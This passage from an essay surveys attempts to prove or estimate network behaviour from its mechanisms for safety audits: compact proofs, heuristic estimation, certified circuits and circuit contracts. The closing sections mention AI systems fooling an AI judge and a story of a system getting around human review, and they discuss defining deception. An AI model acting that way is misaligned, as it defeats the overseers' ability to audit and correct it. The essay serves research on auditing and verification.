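Advocates of decomposing the weights have a good reply to this. Although nobody can collect every possible text, a model has a fixed number of weights, so auditors can account for every one, including those behind a mechanism that has never been active. They can also examine a component without first finding a text that activates it.

The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues doesn't yet cover the whole model. It left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, which hold about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. These matrices may be easier to read, because each token has its own row, but an audit would still have to include them. The decomposition also had about 29,000 pieces that almost never mattered on the training text. An audit for rare behaviour would have to examine those pieces too, along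 with anything else the decomposition left out.

The larger difficulty is that auditors can account for a weight without knowing what it does. Each piece responds to a pattern of activations, and auditors have to work out which texts could produce that pattern after passing through all the earlier layers. They also have to know how the piece combines with others at each nonlinear step, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study. To rule out a dangerous behaviour this way, auditors would need a limit on what the unexplained pieces and the remainder could do together on any input the model might receive.

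## What can be proved about a whole network from its mechanisms?

A guarantee has to hold for every input in a stated set, and the most direct way to prove one is to run the network on all of them. This gives an exact result and requires no understanding of how the network works, but language models have too many possible inputs for it to be practical. Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, which allows about 10^47 possible ten-token texts.

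At the other extreme, someone who understands how a calculator adds can reason from the mechanism and be sure that it adds every pair of numbers correctly, without trying them all. Most proofs about networks lie in between. They use an explanation to reduce the number of cases, and a computer checks the rest.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried the whole range between these extremes in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to run them all. The models answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

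The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the head attends to 25 roughly 480 times as strongly as to 20.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies. Each combines a program, which calculates a number from a model's weights, with a mathematical argument that the true accuracy of any model of this design is at least the number calculated for it. The team measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic the program does.

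One strategy relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that a model that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the sequence 50, 20, 31, 7, for example, the program checks sequences such as 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. These keep the largest and last numbers and fill the remaining positions with a single other number.

Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. They might treat the attention a number receives as depending only on the number's size, then use the worst case for everything this leaves out. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

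| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also avoid going through every set of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct route from the last number to the output, with a careful limit on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

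The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than running every input and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. That is a good result for a proof of average accuracy, but a weak one for an auditor looking for rare failures, because it allows about 790,000 wrong answers, while the average model gives about 13,000. The last proof in the table guarantees only about 57 right answers out of 16.8 million.

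The proofs also measure how good an explanation is. Gross and colleagues got a tighter bound from a proof of the same length when a model fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends judging explanations by whether they allow a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

### How small errors make a bound useless

Tests of a circuit usually hold the unexplained parts of the network at typical values, but a proof has to allow for the worst values those parts could take, because the explanation doesn't rule them out.

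Suppose a network carries a signal of 1 through ten layers, the explanation of each layer is off by at most 0.01, and each layer can at most double any error it receives. The error is then at most 0.01 after one layer, 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 after two, and 0.07 after three. If the network's answer depends on whether the signal is above 0.5, the bound is useless once it exceeds 0.5.

| Layers | Error a proof must allow for | Typical error |
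|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 0.032 |

The last column assumes that the errors are unrelated and that a layer leaves the size of a typical error unchanged. Under these assumptions the explanation is excellent, but the proof still fails at the sixth layer. A layer might double only errors that point in one particular direction, and the real errors might never point that way. But someone has to prove this, and the obvious way is to multiply out all the matrices, the long calculation that the explanation was supposed to replace.

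Gross and colleagues met this problem in single-layer models, where the attention pattern depends on a product of several matrices. When they replaced the product with a much simpler matrix, the error was small. But when they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude too high, and they could prove nothing useful about accuracy. They call the errors from these separate simplifications "structureless errors" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up.

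When the errors have a known structure, a proof can use it. An attention head's weights, for example, always sum to 1. Suppose a head attends to only two words, gives each a weight between 0.2 and 0.8, and each word contributes an amount equal to its weight. Treating the weights separately allows any total from 0.4 to 1.6, but because they sum to 1, the total is exactly 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this rule, among others, to extend findings about a single input to a range of inputs around it. The rule holds because engineers designed attention that way, whereas no similar rule limits how a dictionary's errors combine.

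Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one small task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to produce such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose entries each describe activations at many layers. The method's error limit grows from layer to layer by the same rule as in the ten-layer example.

Part of the new error at each layer arises because the proof computes each feature's effect on a neuron separately, while the neuron responds to all the features together. The proof therefore has to bound the interaction between features, among other things. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for an average of only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost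 no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

The method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but its errors are still too large to prove anything about the whole model, even though this model is far smaller than any an auditor would be asked about.

### Estimates that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, no longer demands proof. Its researchers want to use a network's weights to estimate what it does, treating unexplained parts as independent of one another unless they can show otherwise. In the ten-layer example, such an estimate would put the error near 0.03 instead of 10.23.

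The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the advantage with a program that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, all three hold for one input in 10^18. Nobody could measure that rate by trying inputs at random, but about three million inputs would be enough to estimate the three conditions' rates separately.

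The estimator may not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. If a network gives the same answer on a hundred inputs, only those hundred answers count as known, unless something in the weights explains the pattern. Good test results alone therefore can't justify a favorable estimate for a model that behaves badly elsewhere. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates were usually 2 too low, it should already have added 2.

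An algorithm, rather than a person, would use these explanations to calculate the estimate. The organisation expects them to be in a formal language, possibly as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read.

#### Results on small networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea work for networks with random weights. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates a similar description for each layer in turn, without running the network on any inputs. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU is about 0.40. The method also tracks how neurons vary together, and it becomes more accurate as it tracks more of these relationships.

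The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its new method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer in practice because the researchers hadn't tuned it for the hardware. The method did better still on rare events. With enough computing power for a million samples, random sampling would probably miss an event that happens once in 100 million, but the method sometimes estimated probabilities that small to within 30%.

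Training is the main obstacle to going further. In a wide network with random weights, the distributions of the activations stay close to bell curves, so the method needs only small corrections. Training can make unusual combinations of neurons matter a lot, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The organisation reported substantial progress in 2025 on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It has since set up a contest with AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions, partly because the present methods break down as networks get deeper.

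#### Why such an estimate is not a proof

The three conditions in the example might always occur together. The true probability would then be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. The theorems of Wu and colleagues don't rule this out, because they limit the average error over all the random weights a network might have had. The error on the particular network someone wants to check could still be large.

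The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that an estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong. ARC conjectures that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a structural reason, and that including this reason corrects the estimate. This assumption has worked well for mathematicians and physicists. But an auditor checking for deception needs to catch the case in which harmless parts work together, as the essay recognises, and an estimate that leaves out the structural reason will be too low.

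Explanations may also be too hard to find. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that explanations very probably exist for whatever a network does. He gives less than even odds that they can be found with about as much effort as it took to train the network. He puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

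Two projects published in 2026 prove things about circuits instead of whole networks. They use the word "guarantee" for quite different claims.

Changing a few examples can change which circuit a search finds. To address this, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs an existing search 1,000 times, deleting a random selection of the examples each time. In the standard setting for images, each example has a 60% chance of deletion, and a component joins the circuit only if more than 95% of the searches would select it. If more than 95% would reject it, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. The method makes no decision about the remaining components and leaves them out of the circuit.

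The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, every certified decision would stay the same after any r changes to the examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one. The standard setting gives

r = log(1.5 − 0.95) / log(0.6) ≈ 1.17, rounded down to 1.

So the certificate covers a change to a single image. With larger sets of examples, it can cover up to 59 changes. The team applied the method to the image classifiers ResNet and ViT and to GPT-2 small. On GPT-2's task of picking the right name, the certified circuit matched the accuracy of the ordinary one with 58% fewer connections.

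The certificate does not cover whether the circuit describes the model. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so their outputs must have differed from the model's on at least 87% of the pictures. The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. Requiring stability can also remove the component an auditor most needs to see. If the search selects a component because of one rare example, that component can appear in only about 40% of the runs, so the method drops it.

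In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in small ranges around chosen inputs, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values. They prove separately that the circuit still matches the network on the chosen inputs when the other parts take any values they could have across a range of inputs.

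To check that a circuit matches the network, the researchers join the two into one larger network with a shared input, and a verification program bounds the difference between their outputs. For a network that reads handwritten digits, circuits found by ordinary testing had about 13 neurons, and only 19% of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the range. The certified circuits had about 16 neurons, and all of them did. Finding a certified circuit took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second for an ordinary one. The other networks were also small image classifiers, for everyday objects, traffic signs and pictures from a taxiing aircraft.

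This guarantee does carry over to the model for inputs within its range. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, and the circuit always scores "stop sign" at least 0.3 above every other label. Each of the model's scores is within 0.1 of the circuit's, so that lead can shrink by at most 0.2. The model therefore scores "stop sign" at least 0.1 above every other label and gives the same answer as the circuit. The guarantee places no limit on the model's outputs for inputs outside the range.

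Hadad and colleagues also identify a condition under which adding components to a certified circuit cannot make it fail. Two circuits that each passed for their own task could then be merged safely, whereas the merger went wrong when Mondorf and colleagues joined their "swap" and "reverse" circuits. The condition is that any mixture of activations taken from different inputs could also be produced by a single input in the range. Real networks will rarely satisfy this, because the activations in each layer depend on those in the layer before.

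The circuit also doesn't make the proof easier, because the verification program has to analyse the full network to compare the two. This limits the method to networks that are already small enough to verify. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, used their explanation to avoid most of that analysis.

### What a contract for a circuit would have to say

Programmers can verify software much larger than anyone could check all at once, because they divide it into parts with contracts. The contract for a square-root routine might be that if the input is not negative, the square of the result will be within 0.001 of the input. Someone proves once that the routine meets this contract, and everyone who uses it then only has to show that they never give it a negative number. A full contract also includes what the routine must leave unchanged, so that calling it can't alter an unrelated part of memory.

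Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose something similar for language models. They start from a sentence and every version of it made by replacing words with synonyms. For each block of the model (an attention layer and the MLP after it), they would prove that activations within one stated range always lead to outputs within another. They would also bound the difference between the block and its sparse replacement. If every block's outputs fall inside the range stated for the next block's inputs, the proofs combine into a proof about the whole model.

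Ladner and Althoff have so far certified the gap between GPT-2 and its replacement one layer at a time, without linking the layers. At the sixth layer, the range they can handle is about five times too small for linking. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for that layer reduced the certified gap by about 90%, but they could prove only that two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of sentences when a single word was swapped. They also warn that a replacement can match the model closely and still have no feature for something unsafe.

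Blocks are easier to write contracts for than circuits, because they come one after another and each has its own weights. Circuits run through the same blocks at the same time and share weights, so the promise to leave everything else alone is the hard part. A circuit's contract would have to state:

- which features it reads, and how much interference it tolerates in them;
- what it writes, and how accurately;
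- the most it can add to any other circuit's input, including when it is supposed to be inactive.

Even if someone proved every contract, the contracts would still have to fit together. Suppose there are 1,001 circuits, each tolerates a total interference of 0.1, and each may add up to 0.001 to any other's input. The total interference on one circuit could reach 1, ten times too much. The contracts would fit if at most 50 circuits were active on any input, since the total would then be at most 0.05. But that limit is a claim about the whole model on every input, and nobody can prove it by studying the circuits one at a time.

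### Who could define deception?

Gross and colleagues could prove things about their models because the task, finding the largest of four numbers, has an agreed definition of a correct answer, while deception has no agreed definition. One option is to let another AI system judge the outputs, as the Alignment Research Center suggests for catastrophes. The theorem would then state that the model never produces anything the judge would flag, but a model more capable than the judge might satisfy it by fooling the judge.

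A definition could instead refer to the model's internals, for example by forbidding the model to assert anything it represents as false. That requires an exact way to read what the model represents, so an error in the dictionary would become an error in the definition. Such a definition would also miss the system in Soares's story, which got around human review without asserting anything false.

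The Alignment Research Center has looked for a more general definition that would cover any case in which a model does well in training for the wrong reasons. According to its own account, nobody has yet stated this definition in precise mathematical terms. The researcher who wrote that account thinks the most neglected part of the programme is deciding what the model should do instead.

Developers can define narrower properties exactly, such as "the model never edits its own shutdown script" or "the model never sends a payment without an approval code". A proof of either would be valuable and wouldn't require a definition of deception. But Soares's system could satisfy a long list of such rules, because it sent only instructions it was allowed to send.
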